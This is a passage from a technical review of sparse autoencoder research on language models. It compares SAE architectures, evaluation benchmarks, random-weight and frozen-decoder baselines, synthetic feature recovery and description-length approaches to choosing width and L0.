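| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | Matches a known concept |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents changes one fact in the model's answers but not others | Plays a part in the computation |
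| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else | Plays a part in the computation, and is useful |

SCR starts with a classifier that should recognise people's professions but has learned to rely on gender, because the two coincided in its training examples. The researchers remove the latents most closely related to gender (20 in the main results) and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. TPP uses a classifier for each of several classes, and removing the latents for one class should make only that class's classifier worse. Neither test runs the language model on the altered vectors, so they show whether concepts have separate latents but not whether the model uses those latents.

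RAVEL runs the model with some latent activations changed. The researchers train a mask to choose which latents to change, then replace those latents' activations on "Paris" with their activations on "Tokyo", so that the model's output places Paris in Japan. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how well other facts, such as that people in Paris speak French, are preserved.

In the main results, from SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma, the sparsity-reconstruction frontier was a poor guide to the other measures. For L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. But Matryoshka, which ranked fifth, did best on five of the eight measures over the usual range of L0: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. P-annealing had less absorption than Gated despite preserving predictions less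 well. ReLU ranked last, yet wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores overall.

The probing scores all fell within a narrow range, so ReLU's win may not mean much. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka led by 30–40% on SCR and absorption, which is too large a lead to be noise. But its lead on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. They suggest that a model this small represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. Matryoshka's lead on Gemma also shrank or disappeared at L0 values above 200.

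Widening the SAEs also improved some metrics and worsened others. From 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved for every type. Absorption got worse for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most types but generally rose for Matryoshka. The decline persisted when the researchers removed more than 20 latents, which suggests it didn't occur just because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary. Feature splitting and absorption are more likely explanations. Undertraining may also have lowered the wide SAEs' scores, since all widths had the same amount of training data.

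A wider ordinary SAE can therefore have latents that are individually easier to describe but be worse at giving a concept its own latent. Both can be true because absorption isn't visible in the passages where a latent fires.

### Why the suggested L0 differs

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who were asking a different question, found signs that the right value is about 200 for SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B.

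The L0 range of 50 to 150 is a compromise across the measures in SAEBench. Automated interpretability scores tended to be better at low L0. Reconstruction and absorption improved as L0 rose, and TPP and RAVEL did best above 400. Sparse probing and SCR sometimes did best at moderate values. Karvonen and colleagues say that no single L0 is best for every task, and that combining their measures into one score would be arbitrary. Weighting the measures differently would change the range, and someone who cared only about RAVEL would choose an L0 well above 150.

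Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead wanted to find the L0 at which latents stop blending features, and gave no weight to how easily people could describe the latents. Their SAEs also had half as many latents as the largest ones in SAEBench.

SAEBench partly supports their view. Karvonen and colleagues hadn't expected TPP and RAVEL scores to be best at such a high L0. They suggest that when few latents can be active, each has to combine several concepts, which makes it harder to change one concept without disturbing others. This is close to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's explanation of hedging. But if there were one correct L0, we might expect all the measures of separation to peak near it. SCR and TPP are closely related tests, yet they peaked at different L0s.

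### Ratings by people and language models

Several groups have asked whether the newer non-linearities, which reconstruct better than ReLU, have latents that are easier to describe.

In the Gated SAE study, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues gave latents from Gated and ReLU SAEs to raters who didn't know which type they were seeing. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters were the researchers themselves or colleagues with experience of SAEs. They judged whether each latent was interpretable, answering "yes" (2 points), "maybe" (1) or "no" (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A test of whether they were more interpretable just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The team concluded that the two types were similarly interpretable.

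Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar blind study of Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, with L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. The three types had similar ratings, but each type had only 135 of them. If about 70% of latents were interpretable, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

They also had Gemini Flash, a Google language model, describe 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and then predict their activations from the descriptions. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than Gated ones, but scores varied far more within each type than between types. Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, so the test couldn't detect descriptions that fitted only those passages.

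Anthropic's June 2024 notes describe an independent check in which the team scored 100 latents from Gated, TopK and ReLU SAEs without knowing which type of SAE each came from. They rated how consistently each latent fired on a single pattern and how complex that pattern was, from a single token such as an opening bracket to a theme such as "feelings of togetherness". They found no clear difference between the SAEs. To keep the test blind, they had to hide the passages where latents fired weakly, because those looked different in Gated and TopK SAEs. If the non-linearities mostly affect weak activations, the test would have missed that effect.

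In Anthropic's automated scoring, a Gated SAE and a TopK SAE with k = 20 also did as well as a ReLU SAE that had a lower L0 and a much higher reconstruction error. This favours the newer rules, since they reconstructed better with no apparent loss of interpretability. Together, the studies suggest that changing the non-linearity has at most a small effect on how easily people can describe a typical latent. They don't test whether the descriptions match anything the language model uses.

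### Latents that fire very often

An SAE can have mostly interpretable latents and still be hard to understand if the few uninterpretable ones are active on many tokens. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that latents firing on over 10% of tokens tend to be less interpretable, though this tendency is weaker when L0 is low. They also found that these latents are more common in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated ones.

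Fewer than 80 of each SAE's 131,072 latents fire on at least 10% of tokens. But 70 such latents would contribute at least seven of the active latents on an average token, nearly a tenth of what someone has to interpret if L0 is 75. Studies that sample latents at random will hardly ever include them. A sample of 405 latents would contain about 0.24 of them on average, even if every SAE had 79. The similar ratings for Gated, TopK and JumpReLU therefore provide almost no evidence about the latents where these types differ most.

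The count also depends on where one sets the threshold. When Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues counted latents that fire on over 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at higher L0. Anthropic found a different pattern in its own SAEs:

| SAE | L0 | Latents firing on over 1% of tokens | Latents firing on over 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
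| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| ReLU | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic also examined the latents that fire most often. In a TopK SAE with k = 100, dozens fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. In one with k = 20 and about 256,000 latents, the frequent latents didn't look like a serious problem. Anthropic concluded that researchers should use the newer rules to reach a lower L0, not just a lower error at the same L0. That advice conflicts with the claim that the L0 of most SAEs is already too low.

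The result also led Anthropic to reconsider a penalty based on the tanh function. The team had abandoned it earlier in 2024 because, although it improved reconstruction, it made the latents less interpretable, and many of them were active very often. After seeing frequently active latents in other types of SAE, the team thought the tanh penalty might have been less harmful than it seemed, at least in wide and very sparse SAEs. By January 2025, the team's standard recipe included a tanh penalty.

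Some frequent latents are interpretable. When Gao and colleagues looked at the most frequent latents in their SAEs for GPT-2 Small, the top two were always the same. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more strongly later in a passage, and the other was active on about 35% and fired more strongly near the start. Another fired on about 20% of tokens and responded most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates, but its weaker activations seemed unrelated to repetition. Some frequent latents were also paired with a latent that pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction and had no recognisable meaning. Gao and colleagues suspect that the second latent cancels the first one's false activations, which would make it a product of poor training rather than a feature of the model.

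### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activation vectors. If a description correctly says what a latent does in the model, adding that latent's direction should push the output towards the described concept. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs whose latents have better descriptions also work better for steering.

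They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, one for every combination of three language models, five non-linearities and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they calculated the automated interpretability score from SAEBench for 1,000 latents and used 100 of those latents for steering. To steer with latent f, they changed the activation vector x to

x + α m_f d_f

where d_f is the latent's dictionary column, m_f is a typical scale for it, such as its largest activation, and α is a strength chosen on separate prompts. A language model then rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score combines the three ratings:

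3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so text that mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the instruction gets nothing.

The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 if both scores rank every pair of SAEs in the same order, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the orders are opposite. The result was 0.30, which means that the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The agreement depended heavily on L0:

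| L0 | Rank coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| about 50 | 0.54 |
| about 80 | 0.35 |
| about 160 | 0.18 |
| about 320 | 0.18 |
| about 520 | −0.22 |
| about 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and the value at an L0 of 50 is the only one clearly different from zero. Still, the decline suggests that good descriptions become a worse guide to steering as more latents are active. The coefficient was positive for four of the non-linearities and negative for Gated SAEs, though the negative value could be due to chance.

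Even the better SAEs steered poorly. The average steering score was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, depending on the language model. Wang and colleagues raised it to between 0.29 and 0.40 by keeping only latents that strongly changed the model's confidence about the next token. Latents in the same SAE therefore differ widely in how well they steer, and choosing the right ones mattered more than the average quality of the descriptions.

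They then compared interpretability with the percentage improvement from this selection and found almost no relation (−0.07). They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer best. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the percentage depends on the starting score. If two SAEs both reach 0.30 after selection, one that started at 0.10 improved by 200%, while one that started at 0.15 improved by only 100%. The more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, so they would probably show smaller improvements even if their best latents were just as good. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't test whether the latents with the best descriptions within one SAE steer best.

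The positive correlation is evidence that easily described latents are somewhat more likely to affect the output as their descriptions suggest. But it is too weak to justify choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score.

### SAE probes against plain baselines

Usefulness is the hardest sense of explanatory content to demonstrate, because an SAE has to beat simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this with probes, which might work better on SAE latents than on the raw activation vector.

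The researchers found that SAE probes didn't consistently beat ordinary ones, even in difficult conditions where they had expected an advantage. SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations, spotting poor-quality datasets and building probes that use several tokens, but simple methods did about as well. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that SAEs repeatedly seemed to have an advantage until they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They also warn that, although newer SAE designs have reduced reconstruction error, it may be a poor guide to performance on tasks like these. They don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

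This is compatible with SAEBench and OpenAI's tests, in which SAEs clearly beat a baseline at probing, because that baseline was weak. The baseline classifier could use only as many entries of the activation vector as the SAE classifier could use latents, often just one, and concepts are usually spread over many entries. On Gemma 2 2B, the baseline reached an accuracy of 0.65, and all the SAEs did much better. An ordinary linear probe can use every entry. Both results make sense if SAEs gather a concept into one latent, which makes it easier for people to find, but add no information that a probe couldn't already read from the activation vector.

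Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from those used to train the detector. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also require little compute. Partly because of this result, the team, which includes developers of the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, decided in 2025 to give basic SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

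These studies tested concepts that someone had named in advance, so they don't contradict the argument by Peng and colleagues that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody had thought of. They do affect how we should read benchmarks. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks, and say they kept those tasks to cover a range of criteria. The SAE that scores best on one of them may still be a worse choice for that task than a simpler method.

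## Do the interpretability measures track anything in the model?

An interpretability score of 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing what an SAE scores when there are no learned features to find. Two groups have measured this, one by training SAEs on language models with random weights and the other by making parts of the SAE random. In both cases, several standard scores fell surprisingly little. Other researchers have used games and artificial data, where they know which features an SAE should recover.

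### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had a k of 32 and 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. The researchers used five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Vector for each input token |
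| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | The random values from before training | The random values from before training |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Noise with the same mean and variance as the learned weights | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | Noise with the same mean and variance as the learned weights | Noise, but always the same for a given token |
| Control | Learned | Fresh noise each time the token appears |

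Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, it then received passages with some tokens marked and predicted whether the latent fires on those tokens. The score is the chance that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control stayed near 0.5. The trained and random scores were further apart on small models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

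Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as the vector has entries and a k of 4. It reconstructed much less well than the standard SAE, but its latents got similar interpretability scores, so those scores alone would give no reason to avoid this choice of width and L0. The scores do reflect very poor training, since they were much lower in later layers for SAEs trained on only a million tokens.

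### Why a random network has describable latents

When a network with random weights processes ordinary text, each token still has its own vector. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers probably retain some information about which token came in. An SAE can then learn latents for individual tokens. In layer 12 of the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent fired on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, training simulators and running shoes. A person could easily describe this latent, although the network had learned nothing about any of the three meanings.

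There is also a mathematical reason. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of z active, so an SAE can look for a sparse code in Wx as it could in x. Random layers may also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed either sparse data or Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could represent both outputs almost equally sparsely. They leave open whether preserving sparse structure or creating it matters more in random transformers.

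The latents did differ between trained and random models, but the average score hid the difference. For each latent, the researchers calculated the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t, and then the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, which fits the idea that latents in later layers respond to broader concepts. In the random models it stayed lower. Only the trained model had latents that fired on a wide range of tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Entropy alone doesn't measure quality, because the control had the highest entropy and the worst descriptions.

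Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones. They also allow that an SAE might be describing a random network faithfully, since passing token identities along is a simple computation.

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought that the scoring pipeline partly explained them. This report is second-hand, but the objection is plausible because spotting correctly marked tokens is easiest when a latent always fires on the same word, and random networks have many such latents.

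### Games and formal languages

Chess is a harder test because the input lists moves and the model has to work out the board from them. Researchers can calculate the true position and check whether a latent matches a fact such as "there is a knight on f3". Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study, also led by Karvonen, in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained board-game models than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because many of its concepts are rare and correspond to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. If so, random baselines should be most competitive on concepts detectable from the words alone, which include many of the concepts in probing tests.

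Menon and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with formal languages, artificial languages generated by fixed rules. Their latents were sensitive to the training settings and often had no causal effect on the model's output. A latent can therefore match a variable that the researchers know to be relevant even if the model doesn't use that latent.

### Recovering features from synthetic data

Artificial activation vectors allow a stricter test, because researchers can compare the dictionary with the true directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated vectors from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per vector. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data.

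When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary column. In a more realistic version, the rarest features occurred in about 3 of every million vectors and the most common in about 6 of every 100. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

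Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every vector, which leaves training less room to settle on an alternative solution, but they didn't test this explanation. TopK's success is surprising because one might expect BatchTopK's flexibility to help.

The 7–9% figure makes the failure look worse than it is in one respect, because the SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. The frequencies used in the experiment imply that the top 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–59% of all feature occurrences, and the top 43% for about 99%. These SAEs therefore hadn't missed most of the features active in a typical vector. Missing the rare features is still serious for anyone who wants an SAE to find a rare but dangerous behaviour.

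The test is also very demanding, because 20 features are active in only 100 dimensions. By a rough calculation, the interference on each absent feature has a standard deviation of a little under 0.5, while a typical feature has a strength of about 1, so dozens of the 3,180 absent features will look as strong as one that is present. A one-step encoder will make many mistakes even with the correct dictionary, and a wrong dictionary may reconstruct just as well. The same team's language-model experiments were less crowded, with a typical L0 of 160 in 2,304 dimensions. Still, the task isn't impossible, since TopK achieved near-perfect recovery in the easier version.

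Results on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data described earlier, conflict. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, which didn't include plain TopK, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU were about equal. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same benchmark and measured the average similarity between the true directions and their closest matches:

| SAE | k = 20 | k = 100 |
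| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka came last instead of first. The two teams measured recovery differently and used different training settings, so the order may depend on training as much as on architecture. Recovery also improved for all four SAEs at k = 100, although only 34 features are active on average. This fits poorly with the view that an L0 above the true value damages the latents, at least for these training settings.

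Reconstruction predicted feature recovery poorly in both studies. The clearest case is the Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, it reconstructed the vectors best but recovered the features poorly. When they squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse. They conclude that it was exploiting the accidental overlap between features. O'Neill and colleagues had argued for more powerful encoders, and this result is a reason to test such encoders on more than reconstruction.

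The vectors contained information that the SAEs failed to recover. Ordinary linear classifiers, trained with the correct labels, detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.97, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. Since every feature in this data is a single direction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that language models having more complicated features can't explain all the problems with SAEs.

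### SAEs with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting what an SAE could learn:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary columns keep their random starting directions. The encoder trains as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After each training step, the researchers move any column that has strayed too far back to the limit.
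- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions keep their random values, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens. In their main comparison, which used BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, a baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained SAE scored 0.90. The baseline scored 0.69 against the SAE's 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (the RAVEL test described earlier).

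These figures come from different baselines. The fuller results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds, show that none of the baselines matched the trained SAE on everything:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
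| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

With five latents, for example, the soft-frozen SAE's classifiers got 28% of examples wrong and the trained SAE's got 15% wrong. Across two language models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each SAE had only three seeds, so differences that weren't significant may still be real.

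The SAE with a frozen decoder is also only partly random, because its encoder was still trained. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. If the encoder is frozen instead, the interpretability score falls, with only about 30% of the latents scoring above 0.7. So the score can detect random firing patterns, but not that a latent writes in a random direction, because it doesn't use the decoder.

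The decoder columns of the soft-frozen SAE can partly align with real features, even if none matches a feature closely. A column can keep 0.8 of its length along its starting direction and put 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity with a feature in that perpendicular direction is then 0.6, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They infer that the SAE can't have aligned its latents with real features, but their calculation doesn't rule out this partial alignment.

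Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a component of 0.31. Variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. This is the team's strongest evidence that good scores don't require well-aligned columns. They had also noticed that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, close to its final 86%, when most columns had hardly moved. Most of the reconstruction can therefore come from small adjustments to random directions.

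The way RAVEL is scored explains some of the close matches in causal editing more simply. Half of the score is for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing could get about half marks. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and classified concepts at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The test can barely distinguish a good SAE from a useless one in that layer. Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, because the trained SAE scored well above the frozen decoder there.

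Korznikov and colleagues also tried the baselines with TopK, and the frozen versions again performed nearly as well as the trained one. They take this to mean that TopK's advantage on synthetic data doesn't carry over to language models. But if we can't use these measures to tell whether an SAE has found the right features, we can't use them to conclude that TopK has missed those features. The team describes its results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

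### Can these measures still rank trained SAEs?

A measure that can't distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one may not be able to show which of two trained dictionaries is better. If replacing every learned direction with a random one lowers probing accuracy by only 0.03, then a gain of 0.01 from a new non-linearity is very weak evidence of better directions.

The best reply is that a measure may miss one part of an SAE and still rank SAEs correctly by another part. Trained SAEs can differ in their encoders, and probing may detect that difference reliably even if it gives an SAE with a random decoder the same score as a trained one. Rejecting the measure altogether would require showing that it also fails when comparing trained SAEs.

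*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides evidence for this reply by comparing one of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with two damaged versions. One kept the original encoder but had its dictionary columns shuffled, so that each latent wrote in another latent's direction. The other had random weights throughout and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original, about 125.

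| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The fully random SAE did clearly worse on all three measures, so they track something that training adds. Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or interpretability scores, which confirms that these two measures assess only the encoder. The random SAE still scores high on probing. If guessing gives 0.5, its advantage over chance is about two-thirds of the trained SAE's, probably because some of its 16,384 latents will correlate with almost any concept. A probing score of 0.74 is therefore evidence of learned latents only if a random version of the same SAE scores much lower on the same task.

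Chanin also tested whether the measures rank trained SAEs correctly. Across 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, he correlated benchmark scores with how closely the dictionary columns matched the true features. For concepts that involved features the SAE had room to represent, the rank correlation for probing was between 0.48 and 0.87. Probing therefore ranks dictionaries fairly well even though it doesn't use their columns, which contradicts the strong form of the inference. Training usually improves an SAE's firing patterns and directions together, but freezing or shuffling the decoder artificially breaks that link.

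The correlation has limits. With 16 latents, probing accuracy for single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though the average similarity between columns and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A benchmark with easy tasks therefore can't distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one. Chanin also couldn't check interpretability scores or RAVEL this way, because both require real text or a real language model.

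Two other SAEBench measures, SCR and TPP, did much worse. Both remove latents and check the effect on classifiers. When the tests removed 500 latents, both gave lower scores as SAEs trained for longer. At its standard setting of 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At the same setting, TPP had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's columns matched the true features. Chanin advises against using either measure. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma, because SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which they led.

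Even the better measures often fail to detect the small differences that matter when choosing settings. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including standard one-latent probing, a different variant scored best with each seed. The measures' rankings agreed moderately for SAEs that were very different (an average rank correlation of 0.44) and hardly at all for the similar ones (0.08).

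Repeating the same test on the same SAE also gives slightly different results. Chanin estimates that a difference in one-latent probing accuracy between two single runs must exceed 0.035 to be reliable. With 113 data sets instead of five, the threshold is only 0.004. By the same reasoning, a difference between interpretability scores based on 200 latents must be at least roughly 0.04, so the scores of 0.87 and 0.90 in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison don't establish either a difference or a match.

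The inference therefore holds in a narrower form: a score can't support a claim about a part of the SAE that doesn't affect the score. To show that a new setting gives better dictionary directions, researchers should compare it with a frozen decoder, using a measure that depends on the decoder, such as RAVEL. For a claim about when latents fire, they should compare it with a random encoder that has the same L0. To show that the latents reflect what the language model has learned, the SAE should beat one trained on a random version of that model. None of the 2024 comparisons between non-linearities included this last test.

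## Can a theory of explanation fix the settings?

Gao and colleagues imagined an infinitely wide SAE with one latent for every possible activation vector. No other SAE could beat it on sparsity or reconstruction, so it would rank first if we judged SAEs by their error at each L0. That result is absurd, because each latent only duplicates the vector it reconstructs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three senses in which an explanation can be simple. Parsimony is the number of things it mentions, conciseness is the number of bits it takes to write down, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. L0 measures only parsimony, and by that standard the infinite dictionary is ideal. But its explanations are the least concise possible, because picking one latent out of infinitely many takes infinitely many bits. If researchers minimised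 bits instead of active latents, there might be a best width and a best L0.

### Counting the bits

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies this idea to SAEs. In its setup, a sender describes activation vectors to a receiver, who must be able to rebuild them to within a fixed tolerance. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. The description length is the total number of bits sent, and the best SAE is the one with the shortest description among those that meet the tolerance.

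If each activation takes B bits and the dictionary has n latents, the cost per token is at most

L0 × (B + log₂ n)

This is an upper bound because it includes bits for the order of the latents, which doesn't matter. Naming one latent out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, so naming 32 one by one takes 480, but about 362 bits are enough to identify the same 32 without their order. The table compares this SAE with a much wider and sparser one, assuming 7 bits per activation and dictionary columns of 768 numbers at 8 bits each.

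| | 32 active of 32,768 | 16 active of 1,048,576 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the active latents | 362 bits | 276 bits |
| Sending their activations | 224 bits | 112 bits |
| Total per token | 586 bits | 388 bits |
| Dictionary, sent once | 0.2 billion bits | 6.4 billion bits |

The wider SAE uses about 199 fewer bits per token, which offsets the extra bits needed to describe its larger dictionary after about 31 million tokens. Researchers often train SAEs on far more than that. If Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT-4 holds for so few active latents, the wider SAE would also have a lower error, 0.41 against 0.47. Minimising the number of bits therefore doesn't necessarily mean choosing a modest dictionary. By the formula above, doubling a width of 32,768 raises the number of bits per active latent from 22 to 23, so it shortens the code if L0 can fall by more than about 4% at the same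 error.

The dictionary matters less as the data grows, but leaving it out can be misleading. Suppose an SAE memorised a billion training vectors, with one latent for each. Naming the right latent would take only 30 bits per token. But the SAE would be a bad explanation, because it would need a new dictionary column for every token and would fail on vectors it hadn't memorised. Ayonrinde and colleagues guard against this, at least for small data sets, by measuring the error on test data.

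A short code can also be unreadable, as any compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition they call independent additivity: people must be able to understand each latent without knowing which others are active. They argue that an SAE's decoder is compatible with this condition because it adds up columns, whereas a non-linear decoder might give a shorter code in which the latents make sense only in combination.

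### Which SAEs have the shortest codes?

Ayonrinde and colleagues first compared a publicly released SAE for GPT-2, which has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, with two extremes. The SAE needs at most 1,405 bits per token. One extreme, sending all 768 entries of the activation vector, takes 5,376. The other is a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They report 13,993 bits for it, but they got that figure by multiplying two terms that their own formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits.

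The SAE still needs the fewest bits of the three, but it loses 7% of the variance and the other two lose none. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this comparison slightly unfair. The loss could account for most of the reduction in bits relative to the full vector, because in theory an ideal code for the full vector that also lost 7% would need at most about 1,470 bits.

Their main experiment used images of handwritten digits instead of a language model. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with different widths and L0 values until all had about the same error on test images, then calculated each code's length. In narrow SAEs with a high L0, most of the bits encoded activation values, and the latents were small fragments of digits. In wide SAEs with a low L0, many of the bits identified which latents were active, and the latents looked like whole digits copied from the data. The shortest code came from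 an SAE between these two extremes, whose latents were longer strokes that several digits could share.

Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, so the result is encouraging. But the researchers judged the latents by looking at them, and an optimum for digits can't be used to choose the width or L0 for a language model.

They also worked through a case where sparsity and description length disagree. Suppose that features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The third latent is like the "blue square" latent described earlier. Counting only the bits needed to say which latents are on gives:

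| Tokens with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Minimising L0 always favours a combined latent for features A and B, but minimising description length favours it only when A and B often occur together. This should prevent some of the feature splitting that sparsity encourages. However, the outcome depends on how often A and B occur together in the text, and the language model might represent even a common combination as two separate features.

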